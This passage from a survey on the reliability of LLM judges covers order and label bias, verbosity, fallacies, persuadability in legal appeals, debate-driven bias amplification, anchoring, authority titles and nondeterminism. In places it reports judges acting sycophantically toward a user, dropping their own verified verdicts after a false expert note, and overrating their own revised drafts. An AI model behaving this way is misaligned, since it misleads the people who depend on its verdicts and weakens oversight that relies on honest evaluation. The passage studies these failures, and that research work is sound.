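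Suttle and Lillis conclude that randomness alone doesn't explain why decisions change when the order is reversed, because most models were very consistent when they decided the same cases without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave its usual answer 92% of the time. But at that rate, two runs can disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time, which is more than its 11.2% flip rate. The conclusion is safer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Two of its runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases, but its decision flipped in 18%. Repeating the prompts with the arguments in their original order would have been a better control.

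Recent papers have also measured order bias on summaries and chat answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judges had to pick a winner. The position that judges favour also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once, which matches its lean in the legal cases. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second summary, by 273 to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Because a model's lean may reverse from one task to another, a developer has to run the swap test on the task at hand.

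A judge's confidence doesn't reliably show whether its verdict depends on the order of the answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models judge debates about stories the models had not read. When swapping the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, its confidence fell on average, but it was still above 98% in 25% of cases, where one would expect it to be near 50%.

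### Labels and the last word

In a debate, "order" can mean the order of the speeches or the order in which the prompt lists the two sides. Liu, Liu and He (2024) tested both in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, using written debates from a website where the audience votes for a winner. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked the audience's winner 82% and 86% of the time, while two of the researchers did so 77% and 79% of the time on a smaller sample. The models were fairly accurate overall, but biases appeared when the researchers changed details of the prompt.

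The prompt ended with a question about which side had won and the two possible answers, and both models leaned towards the answer listed second. They also preferred some labels to others. When GPT-4 judged each debate twice, with the labels "A" and "B" swapped between the sides, it chose "B" both times in 36 debates and "A" both times in four. With the labels "1" and "−1", it chose "−1" both times in 166 debates and "1" both times in 11. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between "M" and "N", which suggests that the bias comes from how people usually use a label rather than from its place in the alphabet.

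The most dramatic result is less convincing evidence of bias. When the labels were swapped, so that the side in favour became "Con" and the side against became "Pro", GPT-4 gave the same answer, "Con", as it had under the original labels in 581 of about 1,300 debates. This could reflect a strong bias towards the word, but GPT-4 may instead have judged that the side against had won and used its usual label despite the swap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped names could confuse a model.

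To test whether speaking last helps, they balanced the debates so that the audience's winner was the last speaker exactly half the time.

| Judge | Share won by the side in favour when it spoke last | Share won when the other side spoke last |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 45% |

Both models favoured the last speaker in the balanced sample, while the audience's votes did not, but the balancing may exaggerate this difference. The last speaker won about two-thirds of the original debates, perhaps because nobody could answer the final speech. Some of the last speakers' losses were probably flukes, and the balanced sample overrepresents them. A second audience judging the same debates might therefore also have favoured the last speaker.

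Speaking order still affects newer judges. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage in their debates between AI models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on claims about Covid and climate depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

The wording of the question can matter more than the labels. When Liu and colleagues asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 38%, worse than guessing, while GPT-4's fell only from 84% to 81%. Labels can also affect ratings. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on arguments, found that Mistral-22B tended to choose positive or high labels in almost every task. A model like this could rate a weak argument "high" because of the label rather than anything in the text.

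### Longer arguments and more arguments

A longer argument may contain more reasons, so a judge that prefers it isn't necessarily biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding a text with filler or cutting part of it off. For the supported library argument, the filler might be two sentences about how much everyone values libraries, and the cut might remove the comparison with Saturday's visitor numbers. A judge that scores only by length and a judge that scores by quality will both prefer the original to the shortened version, but only the first will prefer the padded version to the original.

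The Claude model in that experiment chose the complete text over the shortened one 96% of the time and slightly preferred the original to the padded version. All five judges could recognise a more complete text. Shortening a text is therefore a poor test of bias on its own, because biased and unbiased judges both choose the complete version.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge when the word limit rose from 100 to 200 and then to 300. They attributed this to verbosity bias and set strict word limits in their main experiments. But a debater with 300 words can also quote more evidence, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length as the filler test does.

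People also prefer longer texts, so some researchers compare a judge's preference for length with that of people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers model responses in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This is good evidence of bias if a human tie means equal quality, but a tie could also mean that the raters missed a small difference.

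The effect of making more points varies by judge. In the legal cases, the side that made more points won 58.8% of the time with Qwen3-8B as the judge but only 44.7% with Gemini 3 Pro (both with their longer reasoning settings). Telling writers that LLM judges reward extra arguments would therefore mislead them about some judges.

Long debates are also harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four older models, including GPT-4o, rank every argument in a debate. With a plain instruction, the models' rankings of short debates barely matched the reference ranking (average Kendall's tau 0.09). Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised tau to 0.42 and reduced the influence of an argument's length and position. With those examples, tau was 0.35 on an 11-argument act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* and 0.25 on a 39-argument act.

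The standard in that experiment is a formula rather than a human verdict. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5, which rises if other arguments support it and falls if they attack it. The formula ignores the argument's own quality, so an unanswered bare assertion can outrank a careful argument that someone has attacked. Tau may be low partly because the judges' rankings reflect quality that the formula leaves out.

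### Twelve biases and controlled edits

Tests of order and length all change only one feature. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a general method called CALM. The judge gives a verdict on a pair of answers, then judges the same pair again, both unchanged and with one controlled edit, which GPT-4o often writes. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the unchanged pair is judged again.

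The table gives the lowest and highest robustness rates among six judges from 2024. The last three biases use other measures.

| Bias | What changes | Texts | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers | Chat | 56.6–83.2% |
| Verbosity | The length of an answer | Maths and science | 88.4–97.7% |
| Fallacy oversight | The logic of the reasoning | Maths and science | 91.7–98.5% |
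| Sentiment | The emotional tone | Maths and science | 65.1–80.4% |
| Authority | A fake citation | Chat | 66.2–86.5% |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer one answer | Chat | 61.0–79.1% |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail | Chat | 71.3–87.8% |
| Diversity | The author's stated identity, such as "female" | Chat | 67.9–91.4% |
| Compassion fade | The name of the model that wrote the answer | Chat | 83.5–87.7% |
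| Self-enhancement | Whether the judge wrote the answer itself | Chat | – |
| Refinement awareness | Whether the judge knows the answer is a revision | General questions | – |
| Chain of thought | Whether the judge reasons before deciding | Chat | – |

These rates are hard to interpret without the consistency rate. GPT-4-Turbo repeated its verdict on unchanged chat answers 85.6% of the time. Its robustness rates for model names (85.8%), identities (85.5%) and fake citations (84.6%) are almost the same, so those edits changed its verdicts about as often as repeating the test did. On maths and science answers, it repeated 99.0% of its verdicts when nothing was changed, but only 65.3% after a change of tone.

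The first eight biases could affect verdicts on human-written arguments. Compassion fade and self-enhancement matter mainly when models write the arguments, and refinement awareness matters when the judge sees successive drafts. Chain of thought is a feature of the prompt rather than of the text. Ye and colleagues didn't test any of the twelve biases on arguments, so some results may not carry over. Their judges tended to penalise emotional wording, which is sensible in a maths answer. But Wachsmuth and colleagues count emotional appeal towards an argument's effectiveness, so the same tendency could make a judge's effectiveness scores less valid.

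The high scores for fallacies also need careful interpretation. CALM treats an unchanged verdict as a success, but a new logical error should sometimes change the verdict. If the error is added to an answer that was already losing, even a judge that can't recognise fallacies will pass.

### Fallacies as persuasion

A model that can spot a fallacy may still be swayed by it. The newer models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated comments with fallacies lower, but their confidence was similarly high whether or not a comment contained one, so confidence is a poor warning of a mistake.

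To measure resistance, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions with about ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer to each. The test first checks that the model knows the right answer, then that it doesn't accept the wrong one as a bare claim. Only then does the model read up to three fallacious arguments, answering the question again after each. The score is

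LFR@3 = questions not answered wrongly after three arguments / questions that passed both checks.

If a model passes both checks on 80 questions and gives a wrong answer to 20 of them after reading the arguments, it scores 60/80, or 75%. An answer of "unsure" counts as resistance.

Across four sets of questions, the average score was 70% for Llama 3.1 70B, 77% for the 405B version, 84% for GPT-4 and 89% for DeepSeek-V3, all models from 2024 or earlier. Resistance varied widely with the type of fallacy. Llama 3.1 405B resisted circular reasoning 93% of the time but equivocation, which uses a word in two senses, only 29%. On one set, GPT-4 resisted red herrings 85% of the time but appeals to authority only 39%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points, but slightly lowered it for appeals to authority.

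A model that changes its answer may have believed a false premise rather than missed a bad inference. The models that wrote the arguments received invented facts supporting the wrong answer as well as true ones from Wikipedia. Presenting the same invented facts without the fallacy would show how much the fallacy adds to their effect. LoFa tests models that answer questions, so its scores don't measure how a judge would rate the same arguments for cogency.

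### How easily an advocate can move a judge

A judge that ignored every argument would be safe from fallacies but useless. Suttle and Lillis studied this tension using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one of the original judges had dissented in each appeal, so the cases had no agreed right answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. They then tested 20 model judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate judge. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, with the two arguments written by different advocates.

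Because the advocates argued either side at random, each should win about half its cases if the arguments make no difference. For two advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ cases, persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. Judges' average persuadability across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of cases. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

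A low figure may mean either that the judge reached its own view of the case or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. A judge that chose at random would still score about 0.04 over 100 cases per pair, because chance rarely produces an exact tie. To distinguish the two explanations, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases without arguments, then gave it only an argument for the side it had not chosen.

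| Judge | Average persuadability | Flip rate when the order changes | Decisions changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |

Almost any argument could change GPT-5-nano's answer, as the other columns show, even though it looks the most independent in the first. When given two arguments, it apparently couldn't identify the better one. Gemini's and Claude Sonnet's answers were hard to change in both tests, which suggests that these models had reached their own judgment of the case.

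Claude Sonnet was less independent when the prompt also included its original decision, followed by a user's argument against it. The share of changed decisions rose from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A debate judge has two opposing advocates and no single user to agree with, so tests with one persuader may poorly predict how it will behave.

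They also tried to find out whether the judges responded to legal substance or to style. In all eight matchups, an advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself that hadn't, with 51% to 68% of the wins. Better content therefore helped, but usually only a little. The rest of an advocate's advantage could come from style or from how well it used the same material.

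If the LLM judges were responding to quality, human experts should tend to agree with them. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the LLM judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the LLM judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs (kappa = 0.12), so their rankings are a weak standard. We can't tell from them whether the LLM judges were responding to a real weakness in GPT-4o's arguments or to something irrelevant.

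How much persuadability is desirable depends on the task. A judge that rates arguments should always give the better-argued side a higher score. A judge that decides a case also has to consider points that a weak advocate missed, or the party with the better advocate will win too often. Suttle and Lillis therefore don't set a correct level, and they say that how much is too much is a political question. They propose comparing the models with senior lawyers and judges, but they haven't measured how persuadable those people are on such cases.

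## How bias grows from one judgement to the next

Most of the judges discussed so far gave a single verdict on a text. In practice, one verdict often influences another, and a small bias can grow in the process. Judges read each other's reasons, models rewrite a text until their own score for it rises, and developers train new models on the texts that a judge preferred.

Bias amplification is an increase in a bias from one stage of such a process to the next. To detect it, a researcher has to measure the same bias in the same way on both sides of the stage:

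amplification = bias after the stage − bias before the stage.

Suppose the judge that leans towards Sunday opening gives arguments for it 1 point more than equally good arguments against it. If the gap grows to 1.5 points after the judge discusses the arguments with another judge, the discussion has amplified the bias by 0.5 points. If the gap is still 1 point but the scores vary more from run to run, the discussion has only added noise.

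Bias can grow by at least four routes, and each needs its own comparison.

| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judges debate each other | A judge's first verdicts | Its verdicts after the debate |
| A judge sees earlier scores or opinions | Its verdicts on the text alone | Its verdicts on the same text with the earlier score attached |
| A model revises text by its own scores | How far it overrates its first drafts | How far it overrates its revisions |
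| Developers select or train on a judge's scores | The style of all the candidate texts | The style of the selected texts, or of the trained model's texts |

### A judge, a critic and a meta-judge

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate makes judges more biased. They ran four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 919 pairs of chat answers, not arguments.

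1. The judge reads a question and two answers, gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, and explains its scores. The higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.
2. A critic reads the judge's verdict, criticises it and gives its own. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree.
3. The judge reads the criticism and either keeps or revises its verdict. The exchange lasts for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict is final.
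4. The researchers repeat the whole debate with one change, such as swapping the order of the answers. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that survive the change, which Ye and colleagues call the robustness rate.

The table shows the consistency rate under a position swap when R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, judged answers to questions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

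| Critic | No debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| The same model as the judge | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

The other judges also became less consistent. Across all nine pairings of judge and critic, the first round lowered consistency by about 9 percentage points when the answers swapped places and 8 when one answer became longer. Consistency fell by 4 points when the prompt said that most people preferred one answer, and by 11 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Later rounds made little difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias sharply at the start and that more debate doesn't reverse the effect.

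Ma and colleagues also tested meta-judges, which evaluate other judges' verdicts and reasons instead of only the original text (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, 2026). The meta-judge received verdicts from two to four models that had worked independently. Depending on the version, it either selected the best verdict or wrote its own after reading them all. On average, consistency was only 1.4 points lower than when the meta-judge's model judged alone, and consistency under a position swap was not significantly lower. When GPT-4o-mini read four verdicts and wrote its own, its consistency under a position swap rose from 0.793 to 0.854 on the second set of questions.

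### Separating bias from noise

The consistency rate counts every changed verdict, whatever the reason for the change, so it can fall without any increase in bias. The critic's instructions make this a serious possibility. Suppose a critic talks the judge out of a share c of its verdicts, picked at random and regardless of the order of the answers. If we ignore ties, the verdicts on the two orders change relative to each other only when the critic reverses exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2c(1 − c). A consistency rate of C then becomes

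C − (2C − 1) × 2c(1 − c).

With C = 0.772 and c = 0.21, the result is 0.59, about the lowest figure in the table. A critic that reversed about one verdict in five at random would therefore produce the whole drop without favouring either position.

Ties make the measure even more sensitive. If a judge scores two answers 8 and 8 in one order and 8 and 7 in the other, one score has changed by one point, but the measure counts this as a full change of verdict.

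A rerun baseline would help to separate bias from noise. The researchers would run each debate twice in the original order and twice in the swapped order, and record the verdicts after every round. As in the swap test, p and q are the probabilities that the judge chooses a given answer when it comes first and when it comes second. Two runs in different orders disagree at the flip rate, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, while two runs in the same order disagree, averaged over both orders, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is

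(p − q)²,

the square of the effect of position. If debate only adds random reversals, p and q move closer together and this excess shrinks. If debate amplifies position bias, the excess grows. The square hides the direction, so the researchers should also split the flips by position, as in the legal cases.

Ma and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to 0.01. This makes two runs of the same prompt very similar, but swapping the answers can still add noise. The swap changes the judge's first message, which changes the critic's reply, and a trivial difference can grow into a different verdict. A second baseline should therefore measure how many verdicts change after a harmless edit, such as rewording one sentence of the instructions.

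One of their experiments gives some support to the idea that the critic's position bias matters. They replaced the critic with a model modified by PINE, which makes a model's output independent of the order of the two answers. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench was 0.831, compared with 0.793 without debate and 0.648 after debating a copy of itself. But a critic that ignores order also replies more similarly in the two versions of the debate, so it removes noise as well as bias. The modified model was also older than the others, and the judge may simply have found it less convincing.

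The same doubt applies to the good results for meta-judges. A meta-judge that reads four independent verdicts averages out some of their noise, which raises consistency even if every judge is still biased. When the meta-judge had to select a verdict, it chose the PINE model's less often than chance, so it doesn't seem to detect which verdict is unbiased.

### Debates that move scores in one direction

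A directional measure avoids much of this problem because random changes tend to cancel out. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used one on texts much closer to arguments, a set of 600 Korean essays that included argumentative ones. Two people had scored each essay's content, organisation and expression, and the content score covered whether the evidence was sufficient and supported the claim. Six models, from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.5-27B, also scored the essays from 1 to 5. In the main debate, the same model played both a strict judge and a lenient judge, which exchanged scores and reasons over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

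| Who scored the essays | Average score | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | – |
| One judge | 3.35 | −0.14 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | +0.09 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | −0.75 |
| Two neutral judges, after debate | 3.25 | −0.24 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after debate | 2.90 | −0.59 |

Averaging the two roles' scores would have given about 3.15. The debate's result was 0.25 points lower, so the strict judge had more influence than the lenient one. The ranking also got worse, as the correlation with people's scores fell from 0.50 for one judge to 0.42 after the debate.

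Song and colleagues blame the unequal roles more than the debate, because two neutral judges' scores stayed close to the single judge's. But the debate clearly contributed, since the average score from GPT-4o-mini's strict and lenient judges fell from 3.08 before they saw each other's scores to 2.45 at the end. Gemma 3 27B's scores, in contrast, stayed close to the human average throughout.

The wording of the instructions may explain part of the strict judge's influence. In the essay task, after reading the other side, the strict judge "may" raise scores that were too harsh, but the lenient judge must lower scores that it gave without evidence. In a second task, on summaries of news articles, the two judges had similarly worded instructions to correct their mistakes, and the debate ended only 0.12 points below the midpoint. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only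 suggestive.

When the judges couldn't see each other's numbers, their final scores were further apart and further from people's. This suggests that copying numbers wasn't the main cause of the downward shift.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a group can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. In the model, each judge votes for A or B, and m is the average vote, from −1 if all vote for B to 1 if all vote for A. The next round's average is

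m_next = tanh[(J × m + h) / T],

where h is each judge's own lean towards A, J is the strength of conformity, T is the amount of noise, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Take a slight lean of h = 0.1 with J = 1. If T is 0.5, the share voting for A goes from 60% in the first round to 77%, 93% and 98% in the next three. If T is 2, it starts at 52% and never passes 55%.

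Okawa tested the idea with groups of six identical judges, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, that compared answers written by those two models. At temperatures below about 0.5, the judges quickly converged on a preference for their own model's answers, and their agreement with human labels fell. At higher temperatures, the bias grew less.

So noise can protect a group against its members' shared bias, and lowering the temperature to make judges more repeatable may make their debates more biased. This won't hold for every model. When Okawa estimated conformity from debates on a task about gender stereotypes, the GPT-4.1 models tended to move away from the group.

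### Earlier scores and false notes

A judge can also be influenced by an earlier verdict without any discussion of it. In people, anchoring means that an estimate tends to move towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this bias in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The models scored 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts added that the text was a revision, and others also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. With 100 repeats at each of four temperatures, this came to 192,000 evaluations.

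Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score fell by only 0.01 points, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The drop in scores was smallest for code reviews. Each prompt was repeated many times, so random noise is an unlikely explanation, though 20 texts are a small sample of possible tasks.

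This may not be anchoring in the usual sense, because an earlier score of 1.0 should then lower the new score more than one of 3.9. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the size of that score hardly mattered. On one summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27. The judges may have reacted partly to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant number in the same place or high earlier scores, so we don't know whether a high first score would raise the next one.

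How an error spreads depends on whether the next judge responds to the earlier score itself or only to whether it was a fail. If a text deserves a 4, the first judge gives it a 3, and the next judge moves 30% of the way from 4 to 3, the error shrinks from 1 point to 0.3. But if any failing score triggers the same penalty, a score just below the pass mark lowers the next score as much as a very low one does, and a text that one judge wrongly fails is more likely to fail again.

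Seeing an earlier label can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier, wrong label and 11.3% when it did. A warning to disregard such information prevented the average loss of accuracy on messages the first model had classified correctly, but in a separate test on one summary, it didn't reduce the drop in the score.

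A false opinion can sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts for itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that assess whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving data between databases. The judges could run code, open files and query the databases. A false note in the prompt said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. This reversed up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, Claude confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved but still ruled that the agent had failed.

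The researchers ran each case three times with the note and three times without it and compared the majority verdicts, but this doesn't remove all the noise. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a case, the majority of three runs is right about 90% of the time, so a second set of three runs without any note would reverse about 10% of the correct majorities. That 10% is close to the effect of the weakest note, in which a reviewer admitted to only skimming the work, but noise of that size can't explain a reversal rate of 40%. In another test, a note that named a source without making a claim had no more effect than filler text of the same length, so the claim itself seems to matter.

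The strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reversed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. A panel of three models compared the runs with and without the note and classified 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's as over-trust, meaning the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. This behaviour resembles that of the judges that wrote that a claim lacked evidence and still gave it a 6.

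The notes sometimes helped. When Sonnet's own verdict was wrong and the note was therefore right, it corrected itself 30% of the time, whereas it gave up a correct verdict 18% of the time. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful changes to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones to 12%. The outcomes of these tasks can be checked, but a judge of an argument often has nothing outside the text to check, so a false note might have more influence. Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

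### Authority among judges

A job title can determine which of two judges gives way. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model discuss for 12 turns which of two texts was better. The first copy always had the label "General Public". The second had either the same label or one of nine titles, such as "Expert", "Leader" or "Judge". They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on chat answers and conversations.

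In the more controlled experiment, the researchers kept the words of the discussion fixed and changed only the second copy's label. They compared the second copy's verdict after its first message with the first copy's verdicts at different points. For DeepSeek R1 on one set of texts, the two agreed at the start in 93.8% of cases when both were labelled "General Public", but in only 85.0% when the second was labelled "Expert". By the fourth turn, agreement was 98.8% in both conditions. The "Expert" label therefore seems to have changed which copy followed the other. The second copy mostly went along with the first from the start when it was labelled "General Public", but as an "Expert" it kept its own view more often and the first copy later adopted that view.

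Choi and colleagues call this authority bias and conclude that it arises because the titled judge keeps to its verdict while the other is more willing to change. The results for GPT-4o are less clear, partly because its titled judges often scored the two texts as a tie, and the other judge didn't tend to follow a tie.

The experiment measured agreement and had no standard for which text was better, so it can't show that the final verdicts were more biased. But the title gave the second copy no extra knowledge, so the other copy had no good reason to follow it. For example, if a judge called "Expert" is biased towards longer arguments, the other judge may adopt that bias, and averaging their final verdicts will no longer dilute it.

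### Models that revise by their own scores

In self-refinement, a single model writes a draft, scores it, revises it in response to its own criticism, and repeats. Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own text higher than its quality deserves. A model might rate its own text higher than its rivals' because it writes better, so measuring self-preference requires an outside standard of quality.

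Suppose a model writes an argument about the library and gives it 5 out of 7, while experts give it 4.5. After three revisions, the model gives it 6.5 and the experts give it 4.7. The argument has improved slightly, but the model's overrating has grown from 0.5 to 1.8 points, so self-refinement has amplified self-preference by 1.3 points. Someone who saw only the model's scores would think the argument had improved by 1.5 points rather than 0.2.

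*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found this pattern in six families of models on three tasks, including translation. The revised texts became more fluent but did not necessarily meet the task's requirements better, such as accuracy in translation. The models tended to favour text in their own style. Larger models were more resistant to the bias, and external feedback reduced it considerably.

These models are old, and the tasks didn't include rating arguments. Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond revising a single text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that self-preference also grows when a model trains repeatedly on rewards it gives itself, and that political bias can intensify over such cycles. Okawa's groups of judges converged on their own model's answers without revising anything.

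### Selecting and training on a judge's scores

Selection can make a bias more visible even if the judge never changes. Suppose a developer asks a model for several arguments and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge's score is

score = quality + 0.3 × style,

where style is something that shouldn't count, such as a confident tone. Quality and style are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

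The variance of the score is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, so its standard deviation is √1.09, or 1.044. The score's correlation with style is 0.3 / 1.044 = 0.287, and with quality it is 1 / 1.044 = 0.958. The best of 4 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. Multiplying 1.03 or 1.77 by each correlation gives the average style and quality of the selected argument.

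| Arguments to choose from | Style of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 1.69 | 1.77 |

The judge gives style a constant weight of 0.3, but the texts it selects become more confident in tone as it chooses from more candidates. Selection still improves quality, and the bias reduces that improvement only slightly, so a developer who checks only whether the arguments got better may not notice the bias.

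The bias has a larger effect when the candidates are similar in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, style and quality contribute equally to the score, and the style of the highest-scoring of 4 arguments is 0.73 above the mean. If all the arguments are equally good, the judge selects on style alone, and the winner's style is 1.03 above the mean. A bias can therefore decide which of several polished arguments wins, even if it hardly matters when the judge is separating careful arguments from bare assertions.

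If we replace 0.3 × style with random errors of the same size, the winner's average quality is still 0.99 for the best of 4, but the winners no longer share a style. The distinction between noise and bias matters for training because a model can learn a style from the selected texts only if they have it in common.

Suppose a developer trains the model on the best of 4 arguments, and the new model's arguments match the winners' average style but vary as much as before. Each round with the same judge then raises average style by 0.30 standard deviations, or about 1.5 after five rounds. Real training is less regular, since the model may copy the winners imperfectly or produce less varied texts. But as long as the judge rewards the style and the texts still differ in it, each round pushes average style in the same direction.

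The judge itself may also change if developers train it on verdicts. Belief bias, for example, grew during one model's preference training. Silva and colleagues describe Meta-Rewarding, in which one model writes answers, judges them, judges its own judgements and trains on the results. Its designers tried to limit the effects of position and length by swapping the order of the judgements and correcting for a preference for longer ones. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But an LLM also picks the winners on that benchmark, so part of the gain could come from a style that both judges rate highly. Human ratings of the answers before and after each round would show how much the answers had improved.

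## Repeating the same question

Many judges change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so when a verdict changes after an edit or a debate, part of the change may be noise. Researchers measure this noise by giving a judge the same prompt several times.

### Why the same prompt can give different verdicts

An LLM gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

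P(word i) = e^(y_i / T) / Σ_j e^(y_j / T),

where y_i is the score of word i and T is the temperature. It then draws a word at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose that a judge replies with a single letter and, at a temperature of 1, picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which raises the probability of A to 94%. Doubling it reduces them to 2 to 1, or 67%. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the word with the highest score.

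At a temperature of 0, a judge always chooses the most likely next word, but this doesn't guarantee the most likely verdict if it writes an explanation first. Suppose 40% of its sampled explanations begin with "Although" and all of these end in a verdict for A. Another 30% begin with "Both" and 30% with "The", and all of these end in a verdict for B. At a temperature of 0, the judge always begins with "Although" and picks A, even though it would pick B in 60% of sampled runs.

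Some variation remains even at a temperature of 0, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 comes to 1230, since each sum rounds down, but 1230 + (4 + 4) comes to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests from several users in one batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at different times of day.

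These differences matter most when no word is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they had a significant effect on word probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on probabilities near 0 or 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, makes sampling repeatable but does not change the rounding. To remove the rounding differences, the server has to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an open program for running LLMs that can do this. People who use a model through a company's servers depend on the company to offer this option.

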